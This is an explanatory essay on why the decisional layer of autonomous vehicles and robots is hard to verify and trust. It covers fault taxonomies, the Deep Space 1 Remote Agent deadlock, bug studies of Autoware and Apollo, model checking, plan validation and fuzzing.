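# Why the decision-making software of autonomous vehicles and robots is hard to trust

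## The decisional layer, and what it means to trust it

An autonomous vehicle or robot carries software that chooses what the machine does next, such as whether to wait behind a stopped van or go round it, which room to clean first, or when to give up and ask for help. Roboticists call this software the decisional layer. It sits at the top of the machine's software, above the programs that read sensors and drive motors. It draws conclusions from maps, rules, models of what each action does, and estimates of what is happening nearby. Space probes, museum guide robots and driverless taxis all have such a layer in some form.

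Confidence in this layer has lagged behind its abilities. In *Fault Tolerant Planning for Critical Robots*, Lussier, Gallien and colleagues (2007) wrote that a "severe lack of trust" in the dependability of autonomous robots greatly limited their use, and that decisional mechanisms in particular were very hard to validate. Their laboratory, LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse, builds robots and studies dependable computing. Its members combined terms from the two fields into a vocabulary for how a machine's decisions can go wrong.

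### Three layers, and where a car fits them

Until about 1985, most researchers designed mobile robots as three systems working in sequence. A sensing system turned raw readings into a model of the world, a planner used the model and a goal to produce a plan, and an execution system carried out the plan step by step, much as a computer runs a program. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) explains why the results were disappointing. Planning takes time, and the world may change before the plan is ready. A step may also have an unexpected result, and the robot then carries out the remaining steps even though they no longer suit the situation. Gat called the symptom "running researcher syndrome" because somebody has to chase the robot and hit the emergency stop.

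Rodney Brooks's 1986 subsumption architecture did without plans. Simple behaviours reacted directly to the sensors, and the robots moved fast. But a robot with no memory can drive into a wall that its sonar detected a second earlier if the next pulse bounces off at an angle and doesn't return to the sensor.

At least three groups then arrived, more or less independently, at a similar compromise with three layers. Gat explains the similarity by the kind of information each layer stores. The bottom layer runs feedback loops and stores almost nothing. The middle layer stores a record of what has happened. The top layer stores predictions about the future, and its computations are so slow that the robot may switch behaviour several times before they finish. Planning requires prediction, but prediction can also lead the top layer to act on an internal picture that no longer matches the world,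 a risk the bottom layer mostly avoids.

*On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, 2004) calls the three layers decisional, executive and functional. The decisional layer produces a plan to achieve the machine's objectives. The executive layer breaks the plan into sequences of elementary functions, reacts quickly when one of them fails, and passes problems it cannot solve up to the decisional layer. The functional layer combines sensors and actuators into those elementary functions and has to meet real-time deadlines. The boundaries between layers are partly conventional. In the LAAS group's robots, including a museum guide named Rackham, the planner and the executive share one layer, and a checker beneath them, known as a safety bag, rejects requests that break preset rules.

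Car engineers divide the software differently. In the classical design, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes it, a perception module detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds, and a prediction module forecasts their movements over the next several seconds. A planning module then generates a trajectory, which a control layer converts into steering, throttle and braking. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) splits planning into route planning, which finds the way from start to destination; behaviour planning, which decides whether to follow, change lane or yield; and trajectory planning, which calculates the short stretch of driving that carries out the chosen behaviour.

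Suppose a car comes up behind a delivery van stopped in its lane on a two-way street, with a cyclist approaching from the other side. The stages fit the three layers roughly as follows.

| Stage | What it contributes | Place in the three-layer scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A stationary van ahead, a cyclist oncoming | Functional; its output becomes knowledge for the layer above |
| Prediction | The cyclist will be level with the van in a few seconds | Decisional, as knowledge about the near future |
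| Behaviour planning | Let the cyclist through, then pass the van | Decisional |
| Trajectory planning | A path round the van, with a speed at each point | Decisional where it chooses between gaps, executive where it only carries out a choice |
| Control | Steering angle, throttle, brake pressure | Functional |

The match is weakest for the middle layer, the executive. In the architecture that *Self-Driving Cars* (2019) describes, a behaviour selector chooses where the car should be in about five seconds and how fast it should be moving there, and a motion planner computes a trajectory to that position. A separate obstacle avoider may then alter the trajectory, usually by slowing the car. The obstacle avoider functions as an executive, though it isn't called one.

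Because each stage uses the output of the one before, a bad decision may begin well below the decisional layer. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, describes how a misclassified traffic light can lead to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Information can also be lost between stages even when every stage works correctly. Kapse notes that an object detector typically passes on a box and a label and drops the rest of the scene. For the car behind the van, the box and the label "van" would leave out the open rear doors and the driver walking away with a parcel, which a human driver would look at before deciding to pass. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls such interfaces brittle, partly because perception modules may be optimized for detection scores that have little to do with what the planner needs.

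### Knowledge and inference

The 2004 LAAS paper separates incorrect knowledge from faults in the decision procedure. *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* (2005), from the same laboratory, uses that split and describes a decisional mechanism as knowledge plus a means of inference. The knowledge base is everything the mechanism treats as true. For a driverless car, *Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022) lists prior knowledge of the road network, the rules of the road, the vehicle's dynamics and the characteristics of its sensors, to which the car adds a stream of observations. The inference engine is the general procedure that derives a decision from this knowledge. It may search through possible sequences of actions, solve a set of constraints, or apply rules.

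A search engine of this kind treats the problem as a graph. Each node is a state of the world ("behind the van", "alongside it", "past it"), and each link is an action that leads from one state to another. The links come from the domain model, the part of the knowledge base that defines which actions exist, when they are possible and what they change. Suppose the domain model says that the car may never cross a solid white line, and the street has one. The engine examines every sequence of actions, finds none that ends past the van, and reports that there is no plan, so the car waits until the van leaves. The engine has searched correctly, but the domain model omits a well-known exception for passing a stationary vehicle.

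The same engine, with a different knowledge base, could plan the day of a planetary rover. This separation helps whoever has to vouch for the machine, because the engine and the knowledge base need different checks. A mathematician can sometimes prove that an engine's conclusions follow from its premises (soundness) or that it will eventually find a valid conclusion if one exists (completeness). These proofs don't show that the premises in the knowledge base describe the street correctly.

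In practice, the line between knowledge and reasoning is blurred. A heuristic is a shortcut that saves computation but can be wrong, such as "do not consider overtaking unless the oncoming lane is clear for eight seconds". It expresses a belief about traffic, so it looks like knowledge, but it also determines which branches the search never visits, so it is part of how the engine reasons. The executive of the LAAS robots has a library of ready-made procedures and an interpreter that selects among them according to current beliefs. The procedures count as knowledge, yet each contains a good deal of an engineer's reasoning about what to do. In a neural network that learned to drive from examples, nobody can point to where the facts stop and the inference begins. Even there, the blurring is a matter of degree, since many systems called "end-to-end" keep recognisable internal stages and train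 them together, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out.

### Fault, error, failure

People use "failure", "error" and "fault" almost interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines each separately, and LAAS uses the same definitions. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error.

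Suppose a clerk records a one-way street as two-way in a car's map. The wrong entry is a fault, and it stays dormant as long as no route goes near the street. If the planner then produces a route that enters the street from the wrong end, that plan is an error, though nobody outside the car could tell. If the car makes the turn and meets traffic head on, that is a failure. If the passenger changes the destination before the turn, the error disappears unnoticed and the fault is dormant again. A car can therefore run for a long time without failing and still have any number of faults.

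The chain also links components, because one component's failure is an external fault for the next. If a perception module reports a clear lane when a motorcycle is in it, the module has failed, and the planner receives faulty knowledge. An investigator therefore has to decide where the decisional layer begins before determining whether it failed.

According to Avizienis and colleagues, a service can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The second kind of failure matters a great deal for decisions. For example, the car that waits all afternoon behind the van may comply with its entire specification.

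These terms underlie the definition of dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". The word "justifiably" matters because a robot could in principle be excellent while its makers had no good reason to believe so. Since every real system fails sometimes, the same paper offers a second definition as a working criterion, under which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It also groups the field's methods by what they achieve. Preventing and tolerating faults give a system the ability to deliver good service, while removing faults and forecasting their effects give people grounds for confidence in that ability.

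### Robustness, fault tolerance and acceptable service

Robots face problems that a payroll program does not, and roboticists speak of robustness where computer engineers speak of fault tolerance. When the LAAS group took up the term "robustness", the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, had already recorded seventeen definitions of it. Lussier and colleagues proposed distinguishing robustness from fault tolerance by the source of the problem. Robustness is correct service despite adverse situations caused by an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in the light. Fault tolerance is correct service despite faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software bug.

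They also distinguished adverse situations that the specification names from those it does not. A car's designers may list heavy rain and the loss of a radar, and specify a reaction to each. They are unlikely to list a mattress sliding off a roof rack, or a software update that delays one camera's images by half a second. An engineer can at least check that the intended reaction to a named situation exists and works. The specification gives no reaction to check for an unnamed situation, so whether the machine tolerates it depends on how general its reasoning is, or on luck.

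The first of these distinctions is hard to apply to sensors, as the group conceded. A low sun that blinds a camera is part of the environment, but a camera that cannot cope with a low sun is arguably defective. The distinction is still useful inside the decisional layer. A car may wrongly treat a lane as clear because a lorry hides a cyclist, or because the tracking software has dropped the cyclist from its list. The error is the same in both cases, but being more cautious about what the car cannot observe addresses only the first and would not repair the tracking software.

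Both definitions rely on the phrase "correct service", which is too strong a standard for a decision. The car behind the van might wait for forty seconds and then pass. The wait was sensible if the van was about to leave, but if its driver had gone to lunch, it delayed the cars behind for no reason. The car could not have observed which was true when it decided. LAAS therefore refers to the acceptability of decisions, which an observer can often judge only afterwards, once the consequences are known. Even then the judgment needs care, because the outcome doesn't always reflect how reasonable the decision was.

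### The LAAS classification of faults

The group classifies the faults in a decisional mechanism by whether they lie in its inference or its knowledge. These faults are ordinary, so the examples here come from ordinary machines.

Inference faults are either design faults or programming faults. In a design fault, the engineers chose a procedure that cannot do the job, even if it is coded perfectly. For example, a delivery route program that always chooses the nearest remaining address will produce inefficient routes on some days, because it can leave a distant stop for the end. In a programming fault, the procedure is sound but the code does not follow it correctly. For example, a scheduler that calculates a trip's duration by subtracting one clock time from another will produce a negative number if the trip crosses midnight.

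A neglected situation is one that the developers didn't foresee, or foresaw but left out. For example, a hospital delivery robot may have procedures for calling, entering and leaving a lift but none for a lift that is out of order, so it stands in front of the doors and calls the lift again.

The engine ranks its options using decision criteria, which can be faulty even when all its facts are right. For example, a navigation app that minimises only travel time will send a lorry past a primary school at half past eight to save thirty seconds. Its map and arithmetic are correct, but its criteria leave out the danger to children.

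The engine may rank its options sensibly but have missing or wrong facts about the world. For example, its map may still show a bridge that the council closed last year, or lack a roundabout that opened last month. The one-way street above is another example.

Dynamic knowledge is the part of the knowledge base that changes while the machine runs, and it can become false even when no engineer has made a mistake. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner records that the bedroom door is open, and then someone shuts it. The fact was true when the robot recorded it, but the plan for the next ten minutes now runs through a closed door. Gat wrote about the same problem, which he described as internal state that loses sync with reality.

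The scheme is useful mainly for working out where to make a repair. It gives no frequencies, so it cannot show which branch deserves the most money. Its branches also overlap, since a neglected situation is often a missing fact on a larger scale. Nor can an onlooker see the causes it classifies. If a car stops in the middle of a junction, the cause could belong to any branch, and an investigator needs a record of what the knowledge base contained at that moment to find out which.

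### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, whereas trust is something people place in it and may misplace. Avizienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence", and add that the acceptance may be implicit, unthinking or even unwilling, as when someone has no alternative. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless taxi depends on its decisional layer without having explicitly agreed to. Avizienis and colleagues also suggest gauging trust by how little a person or system does to guard against the other's failures. By this measure, a passenger asleep on the back seat trusts the car more than one who sits with a hand near the stop button, regardless of what either says.

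LAAS names the two errors an operator can make in trusting a machine. Misguided optimism is trusting the machine more than is warranted, as when a driver lets the car steer itself on a motorway for a week without trouble, then starts reading messages at the wheel. Incredulity is disbelieving a correct decision, as when a car brakes because its radar has detected a child behind a hedge, but the driver sees an empty road and overrides the braking by accelerating, just before the child steps out. Operators are more prone to both errors with a decisional layer than with a thermostat, because the layer's choices can look odd for good reasons, and its past success is little evidence of how it will handle new situations.

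Something that raises trust may leave trustworthiness unchanged, and vice versa. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reported that the robotaxi company Waymo had long used statistics to argue that its cars were safer than human drivers, and that after several deadly incidents involving pets it tried another approach, publicly describing the structure of its software. That description, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), promises safety that is "proven, not just promised". In August 2026, Waymo (2026) went further and argued that nobody can build trust with a black box. It reported that a separate onboard AI-based system monitors every trajectory the main driving software proposes.

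An independent monitor makes a car more trustworthy if the monitor works, but a description of it makes people more inclined to trust the car whether or not it works. The description still has some value as evidence, because an outside engineer can use it to identify which component to examine and what claim to test it against. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) set the company's warnings about single end-to-end systems beside newer rivals' hopes of catching up by using them.

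### Why ordinary software assurance falls short

Showing that a driverless car's decisions deserve trust is a separate task from getting the car to drive, and the usual tools of software engineering are poorly suited to it. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) covers planning and control only briefly, on the grounds that they are not the main challenges of development. That may be fair if the goal is only to get the car to drive.

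Ordinary assurance starts from a specification. Engineers write down what the program must do for every class of input, test or prove that it does so, and remove the faults they find. This works well for a lift controller, which has a few dozen relevant states and a right response to each. Nobody can write a complete specification for a decisional layer. "Reach the station without endangering or obstructing anyone" is a fair statement of purpose, but a tester cannot work out from it what the car should do behind the van. If engineers could list every situation with its proper response, they could store the list and do without a planner. Gat discusses one such attempt, the "universal plan", which works out the correct action for every possible state in advance. Clever encoding makes this feasible in some restricted settings, but it fails where a robot cannot tell which state it is in, which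 happens most often when something unexpected has occurred. Engineers are left with a partial specification, so a car can pass every test derived from it and still fail in a way that Avizienis and colleagues attribute to an inadequate specification.

The environment is also open. Testers can't list everything a car will meet on the road the way they can list the fields of a tax form, and the situations that matter are often combinations, such as low sun, a wet surface and a cyclist carrying a ladder. Most faults that survive in large, complex software are what Avizienis and colleagues call elusive, meaning that they become active only under rare combinations of internal state and outside request, which testers struggle to reproduce. A company can reduce the problem by declaring an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which it considers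 the car fit. This helps a good deal with snow and motorways, but less with the cyclist carrying a ladder, who could appear on any street in the domain. *Fault tolerant planning*, a later LAAS article, considered advances in formal verification and intensive vehicle testing, and concluded that engineers still could not guarantee the removal of every fault left over from development.

It is also hard to define what counts as passing a test. A program that sorts names has one right output, which a tester can store and compare with the result. The car behind the van can wait, pass at once if the cyclist is far enough away, pass after the cyclist, or turn round and take another street, and all four may be acceptable in the same situation. If the tester stored one of these as the right answer, the other three would fail. A looser rule, such as that the car must not hit anything, would pass a car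 that stayed behind the van all day. Testers call the search for a usable standard the oracle problem. It recurs with each new version of the software. If the old planner waited for the cyclist and the new one goes first, the tester still has to work out whether the difference is a fault.

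## Faults in the inference engine

The planner in a driverless car runs several short rounds a second because the street changes while the car drives. When the car is behind the delivery van, each round starts with a snapshot that includes the car's position and speed, the van, the cyclist, and a forecast of where the cyclist will be over the next few seconds. The engine turns the snapshot into a problem with a starting state, a goal (to be back in the lane beyond the van) and conditions that every plan must meet, such as a metre of clearance from the cyclist. It then builds up sequences of actions, drops those that break a condition and scores the rest. The sequence with the best score becomes the plan, and the layer below starts to carry it out.

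The software has to finish each round by a deadline, because the car keeps moving while the computer works. *VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) describes a vehicle that drives at 5.6 metres per second (about 20 km/h), brakes at 4 m/s² and takes 164 milliseconds on average to get from a sensor reading to an action. It travels 0.92 metres in that time and another 3.92 metres while braking, so it has to detect an obstacle at least about 5 metres away to avoid it. Each extra tenth of a second of planning would add 56 centimetres to that distance.

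### Soundness, completeness and tractability

A planner is sound if, given its knowledge base, every plan it returns reaches the goal without breaking a condition, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A problem is tractable if the computing time grows slowly enough with the size of the problem, which computer scientists usually take to mean no faster than a fixed power of the size.

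Searching every possible sequence of moves in traffic would take far too long. Suppose the car can choose among five manoeuvres at each step (carry on, slow down, stop, move left, move right) and each of four other road users can do one of three things. That makes 5 × 3⁴ = 405 combinations per step. Over eight steps there are 405⁸ sequences, or about 7 × 10²⁰. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 23,000 years to check them all. A fifth road user would multiply the total by 6,561.

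Robot arms have the same problem. Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021) note in *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots* that the computation needed to plan a movement grows exponentially with the number of independent ways the robot can move, and that roboticists have therefore relied on approximate methods for two decades. In one of the most common, the probabilistic roadmap, the software picks a set of poses in advance and connects neighbouring poses with short motions. When the robot needs to move, the software discards the motions that would hit an obstacle and looks for a route through the rest.

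Such an engine can be sound, as far as its collision check is accurate, but it isn't complete, because a safe path may exist that none of the stored motions follows. The car's planner can miss a safe path in the same way if it only tests sideways shifts in steps of half a metre. If the only safe line past the van lies between 1.1 and 1.4 metres to the left, the planner rejects shifts of 1.0 and 1.5 metres and returns no plan. A finer grid would include a safe shift but take longer to search.

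Engineers give up completeness sooner than soundness because the consequences are usually milder. A car that misses a valid plan waits needlessly behind a van, while one that follows an unsound plan may hit a cyclist. Waiting can also be dangerous, for example on a level crossing. The pruning rules and cost weights that determine what the search leaves out are heuristics and have their own faults.

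### Late, impossible and unstable plans

The best-documented case of a planner running out of time is that of NASA's Remote Agent, an experimental program that took control of the space probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. Remote Agent could use at most 45% of a 20 MHz processor. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes a planner that started from an incomplete plan and added constraints until the plan was complete. When it hit a contradiction, it went back to its most recent choice and tried another. When a much earlier choice caused the contradiction, an engine that works this way tries every variation of the later choices before it changes the earlier one, a problem engineers call thrashing.

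In the last months before the flight, after formal testing of the planner had ended, the team found several cases where the planner worked correctly but thrashed past its time limit. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) gives three reasons. The testers had assumed that the probe would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. Mission constraints had forced the team to replace a six-day scenario with a two-day one, which removed the slack between activities. The test generator covered every pair of parameter values, but one failure depended on three values at once (the time to start the engine, the time to the next navigation window and the length of a turn).

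The team redesigned the scenario to avoid the difficult combinations. It also identified by hand the 25 moments when a replan would change the structure of the plan, and wrote 88 tests around them. The tests revealed two more bugs, and the results implied that the planner would still find no plan at about 0.5% of possible start times. That was tolerable for a probe that made a few plans in two days and had a contingency procedure. A car that replanned ten times a second with the same failure rate would miss a deadline every twenty seconds on average.

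Search time is also hard to predict from tests, because a small change in the input can send the search down another path. When the Remote Agent made its first plan in flight, it backtracked far more than an identical planner had on the ground the day before, which alarmed the team. The plan was correct. The probe's file of target asteroids differed slightly from the copy on the ground, so the two planners had solved different problems.

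Many car planners compute a trajectory by optimisation: they search for the best-scoring path that satisfies a list of constraints. Sometimes no such path exists. A car travelling at 15 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 22.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, every trajectory breaks the constraint against collisions, and a strict solver returns nothing just when the car most needs to brake. Engineers therefore often let the solver break some constraints at a heavy penalty, so that it returns the least bad trajectory. That trajectory may be unsafe, so another part of the software has to check how badly it breaks the constraints. A solver that improves its answer step by step may also give up when a solution exists, and this failure looks exactly the same as one caused by an impossible problem.

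An algorithm that is correct with exact numbers can return an unsafe plan when a computer rounds them. A common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. Many map systems give a position in metres north of the equator, which for Toulouse is about 4.8 million. At that size, neighbouring values in the 32-bit format are half a metre apart. A planner that stored positions this way could calculate a clearance of one metre from a cyclist when the true clearance was barely half a metre. Using a longer number format or measuring from a point near the car fixes the problem.

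A series of plans can also be bad even when each plan is sound. Suppose that waiting behind the van has a penalty of 10.0, and that the penalty for passing it changes from 9.9 in one round to 10.1 in the next because the measured speed of the cyclist fluctuates. The car edges out, brakes, and edges out again. Either plan would be acceptable if the car kept to it, so checking one plan at a time doesn't reveal the fault. The usual remedy is to keep the old plan unless the new one is better by some margin. If the margin is too wide, however, the car will be slow to drop a plan that has gone bad.

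### When the hardware corrupts the computation

Radiation and temperature changes can flip a bit inside a processor. If the program crashes or hangs as a result, the system can restart it. Silent data corruption is worse because the program keeps running with a wrong value, which may turn a command to slow down into a command to accelerate.

Wan and colleagues injected such errors into Autoware, an open-source driving system, and measured how often they altered its final output. The rate was 20.3% for the program that steers the car along its path, and 70.8% and 80.2% for two programs that process the resulting commands. Perception programs were far more resilient because one wrong pixel seldom matters among masses of visual data, whereas planning and control handle a few numbers that all matter. The three programs with high rates run at the very end of the chain, so the results apply more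 to carrying out a plan than to searching for one. The rates also include harmless changes in the output.

Shah and colleagues studied faults in the search itself, in chips that speed up motion planning. For each possible motion, such a chip stores a three-dimensional model of the space the robot would sweep through and compares it with the positions of obstacles. A flipped bit can remove part of that model. The chip then can't detect an obstacle in the missing part, so it classes a colliding path as safe. A proof that the algorithm is sound doesn't rule out this error, because it assumes that the hardware executes the algorithm correctly.

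Duplicating the hardware catches most of these errors, and Tesla and Nvidia both do it in their driving chips, but it uses more energy and silicon. Both research groups recommend protecting the most vulnerable parts first. Shah and colleagues ranked the stored bits by how much of the robot's swept space a flip would leave exposed to obstacles. Protecting the highest-ranked bits gave a failure rate 12.3 times lower, on average, than spreading the same protection evenly.

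### Bugs in open driving software

Companies rarely publish the faults in their planners, so most of what outsiders know about programming faults comes from open-source projects. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined 16,851 code changes in Autoware and in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. They found 499 bugs and classified them by 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 kinds of component.

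Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the work to 1,331 fixes made in the same two projects up to November 2023. Changes to path planning were the largest group, at 22.9% of repair patterns. The share was 27.3% in Autoware and only 9.2% in Apollo, and since three-quarters of the fixes came from Autoware, the combined figure mostly describes that project. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to Autoware's larger planning module and its openness to outside contributors. In OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program, Tang and colleagues counted 235 bugs, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). Of these, 25.95% concerned planning and control, while the largest group, at 31.48%, concerned the interface with different models of car. Because the studies count different things, they support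 only the loose conclusion that planning is a major source of repairs in these projects but seldom accounts for much more than a quarter of them.

Most of the causes are mundane. Among the repairs to the code itself, 23.9% corrected a call to another piece of code and 18.3% changed an "if" condition. In one case, the program was supposed to discard a list of signals from perception once the list was too old, but it emptied a list from another source instead. Developers fixed this by changing a single name. In 147 cases, developers added a condition for a special case that the code had ignored, which resembles what the LAAS classification calls a neglected situation. The symptoms include crashes, hangs, wrong speeds, poor positioning in the lane, and mistakes at traffic lights and when stopping or parking.

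A problem that appears in the planner doesn't always start there. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which proposes a method for diagnosing faults in autonomous heavy vehicles from incident recordings, cites a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in seven robot systems. In that study, failures often involved several communicating components even when the fix changed only one file.

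Concurrency faults, which arise when tasks running at the same time interfere with each other, made up only 0.3% of the repair patterns that Chen and colleagues found. This low share is weak evidence that such faults are rare, because the sample includes only completed repairs confined to a single file. A fault that appears once in several thousand runs, like one in the Remote Agent, may never be repaired because nobody can reproduce it.

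### The Remote Agent deadlock

The Remote Agent had three engines: a planner, an executive that ran the plans, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone that worked out which parts of the spacecraft had failed. All three were general-purpose programs that used models of Deep Space 1, and NASA intended to reuse them on other missions with new models. The executive failed in flight, and the planner had no part in the fault.

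The team ran hundreds of scenarios on basic simulators, a few of the most likely faults on a better one, and only the expected course of the mission on the most realistic equipment, where it could fit in ten tests in four weeks. Between April 1997 and April 1999, developers and testers filed 580 problem reports, including 233 about the planner and 100 about the executive. Very few concerned the reasoning engines themselves. Engine problems made up less than 10% of the planner reports, and the last dated from September 1998. The team had focused on testing the models and expected those tests to exercise the engines too.

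The experiment began on the morning of 17 May 1999. About twenty hours later, at around seven the next morning, the controllers noticed that the Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting as planned. The executive was stuck, although the rest of the software and the spacecraft were working normally. The controllers collected what information they could and ended the run, which had achieved about 70% of its objectives. They had found the cause by late afternoon.

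Havelund, Lowry and colleagues reproduce the faulty code in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. Two tasks inside the executive took turns, and each slept until the other signalled that something had happened. To avoid missing an earlier signal, a task first checked a counter of past signals and slept only if the count had not changed. The check and the sleep were separate steps, and the deadlock was possible because the scheduler, which shares the processor among tasks, could switch tasks between them.

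1. The first task looks at its counter and finds no new signal.
2. The scheduler switches to the second task before the first has gone to sleep.
3. The second task sends its signal. The counter goes up, but the signal wakes nobody, because nobody is asleep yet.
4. The second task goes to sleep until the first one signals.
5. The first task resumes where it left off. It has already looked at the counter, so it goes to sleep too.

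Each task was now waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The fix is to make the test and the wait a critical section, code that the scheduler cannot interrupt.

The gap between the check and the wait was tiny, and the team could not control when the scheduler switched during tests. The fault appeared within a day in space, though it had not appeared in over 300 hours of system tests at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory or, according to Bernard and colleagues, in thousands of runs of the same race on ground computers.

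The team wrote a patch, but the managers of Deep Space 1 decided not to send it to the spacecraft because they thought it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in the six hours they still needed. On Friday the unpatched software ran a new scenario, which the team had designed and tested overnight, and achieved the remaining objectives. The project had been similarly cautious about fixing bugs all year, because every repair changed a system that had already been through several rounds of tests and made the results of those tests less reliable as evidence. In the months before the flight, a review board rejected 18 of 66 requests to change the software, including six of the last ten.

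### Model checking

Two years before the flight, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had used SPIN, a model checker, to find the same kind of fault in another part of the executive. The user writes a finite-state model of the program and specifies a property that should always hold. SPIN then explores every state the model can reach, through every order in which the scheduler might run the tasks. If it finds a state that breaks the property, it prints the sequence of steps that led there.

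Testers can't cover every order in which concurrent tasks might run their steps just by repeating tests. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each test run tries only one, usually a common one.

The Ames group modelled the part of the executive that stopped tasks from making conflicting demands, such as turning a camera on and off at once. Each task had to lock a property of the spacecraft before changing it. A monitoring program slept until something changed, then checked that the spacecraft still matched the locks. The group used SPIN to check, among other things, that whenever a locked property failed, every task that relied on it would eventually stop. SPIN found a counterexample in which the monitor checked for new events, found none, and went to sleep just after one had arrived. This flaw was one of five errors the analysis found, and the developers acknowledged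 that tests would probably have missed them.

The search took between half a second and 20 seconds, but building the model took about twelve person-weeks because the analysts had to reduce about 3,000 lines of code to 500 by hand. They never proved that the reduction preserved every bug, so finding no errors would have been weaker evidence than the errors they found.

After this analysis had ended, the developers wrote the code that later failed in flight. The analysts did not go back to check it, since their purpose was to evaluate the method. After the deadlock, Havelund and colleagues set themselves a test. They obtained the source code on a Friday, knowing only that the fault involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. One team read the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines, and a second team modelled them without being told what to look for. By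 Sunday morning the checker had found the deadlock in the second team's model. However, members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997 and used the tool to confirm a suspicion, so the exercise doesn't show that a model checker would have found the fault unaided in the whole program.

Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues later ran a more controlled comparison, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*. They took the executive of an experimental rover and restored errors that its developers had made and corrected. Separate teams then searched for the errors using ordinary testing, model checking, and runtime analysis, which examines a single run for signs of errors that could occur in other runs. The results of the three methods differed most clearly on concurrency errors.

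| Planted error | Ordinary testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Hardest deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Two tasks using the same data at once | Missed | Found in all three versions of the code | Found in the last version only |

The runtime tool could not detect the kind of deadlock that stopped the Remote Agent, in which a task waits for a signal that never comes. The model-checking team lost hours early on to a false error report caused by the model's simplified treatment of time. Runtime analysis did best on errors in how the rover carried out its plans. Brat and colleagues claimed no statistical validity because the study involved so few people and errors. Still, the result agrees with the Remote Agent's history, and Bernard and colleagues gave a good reason to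 focus on engines. An engine stays the same from mission to mission, so the work of verifying it can be spread over all of them.

### Checking the plans instead of the planner

A full planner is usually too large to model-check. Engineers can instead leave it unverified and use a separate program, called a plan validator, to check each plan it produces. The validator takes the domain model, the starting state and the finished plan, and steps through the plan one action at a time. At each step it checks that the action is possible and works out what the action changes, and at the end it checks that the goal holds. This is much easier than planning because the validator follows only one sequence of actions, whereas the search space in the earlier example contained 7 × 10²⁰ sequences of eight steps.

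Planning researchers have long used a validator called VAL to check the entries in their competitions. Because validators can also contain bugs, Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich built one with a computer-checked proof of correctness. It handles classical planning, in which actions have fixed and certain effects. Any plan it accepts is correct according to the domain model, even if the planner that produced it has bugs. A validator thus restores soundness but not completeness, because it only checks the plans that the planner finds. It also doesn't check the domain model itself, so if the model is wrong, the planner can produce a faulty plan and the validator can accept it.

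Fuzzing looks for faults by running a program on a stream of automatically varied inputs until it misbehaves. *DriveFuzz* (2022) did this with whole driving systems in a simulator, choosing new scenarios based on how well the system drove. It found 17 bugs in Autoware and 13 in Behavior Agent, a simpler driving program. Any vehicle or pedestrian approaching from behind or from the side was enough to trigger some of them. *DriveFuzz* argues for running the whole system because a perception bug may look harmless on its own and still make the planner misbehave. The disadvantage is that the fault can be anywhere, including in the simulator. In one scenario, Autoware steered ever further to the left and the car ended up in a building because the simulator had applied its commands wrongly.

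A fuzzer detects only the kinds of misbehaviour it is built to detect. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues searched for planners so cautious that they give up the journey or badly delay it. They treated this excessive caution as a security weakness, since an attacker could provoke it from the roadside. A fuzzer can also miss a fault because it never generated the scenario that triggers it, whereas a model checker that finishes has covered every state of its model.

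### Proofs about what an agent decides

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues have applied model checking to the decisions themselves. They put the high-level choices into a rational agent, a program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, and rules that connect them. A rule might make the agent form the intention to pull out if it believes the oncoming lane is clear and has the goal of passing the van. Lower layers still calculate the steering. Their checker extends Java PathFinder, the tool that Havelund and colleagues used on the deadlock. The checker gives the agent every combination of beliefs that the sensors could produce and follows every choice the agent could then make.

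The method suits an agent because the agent has a small number of yes-or-no beliefs. Ten beliefs give 1,024 combinations at each update, which a checker can manage for a short series of updates, while the raw camera images behind them have far too many possible values to enumerate. An engineer can then prove statements such as "the agent never starts to pass while it believes that a cyclist is coming", which is a stronger result than any number of test drives could give. Because the beliefs and intentions are explicit, a counterexample shows which rule led to the bad choice.

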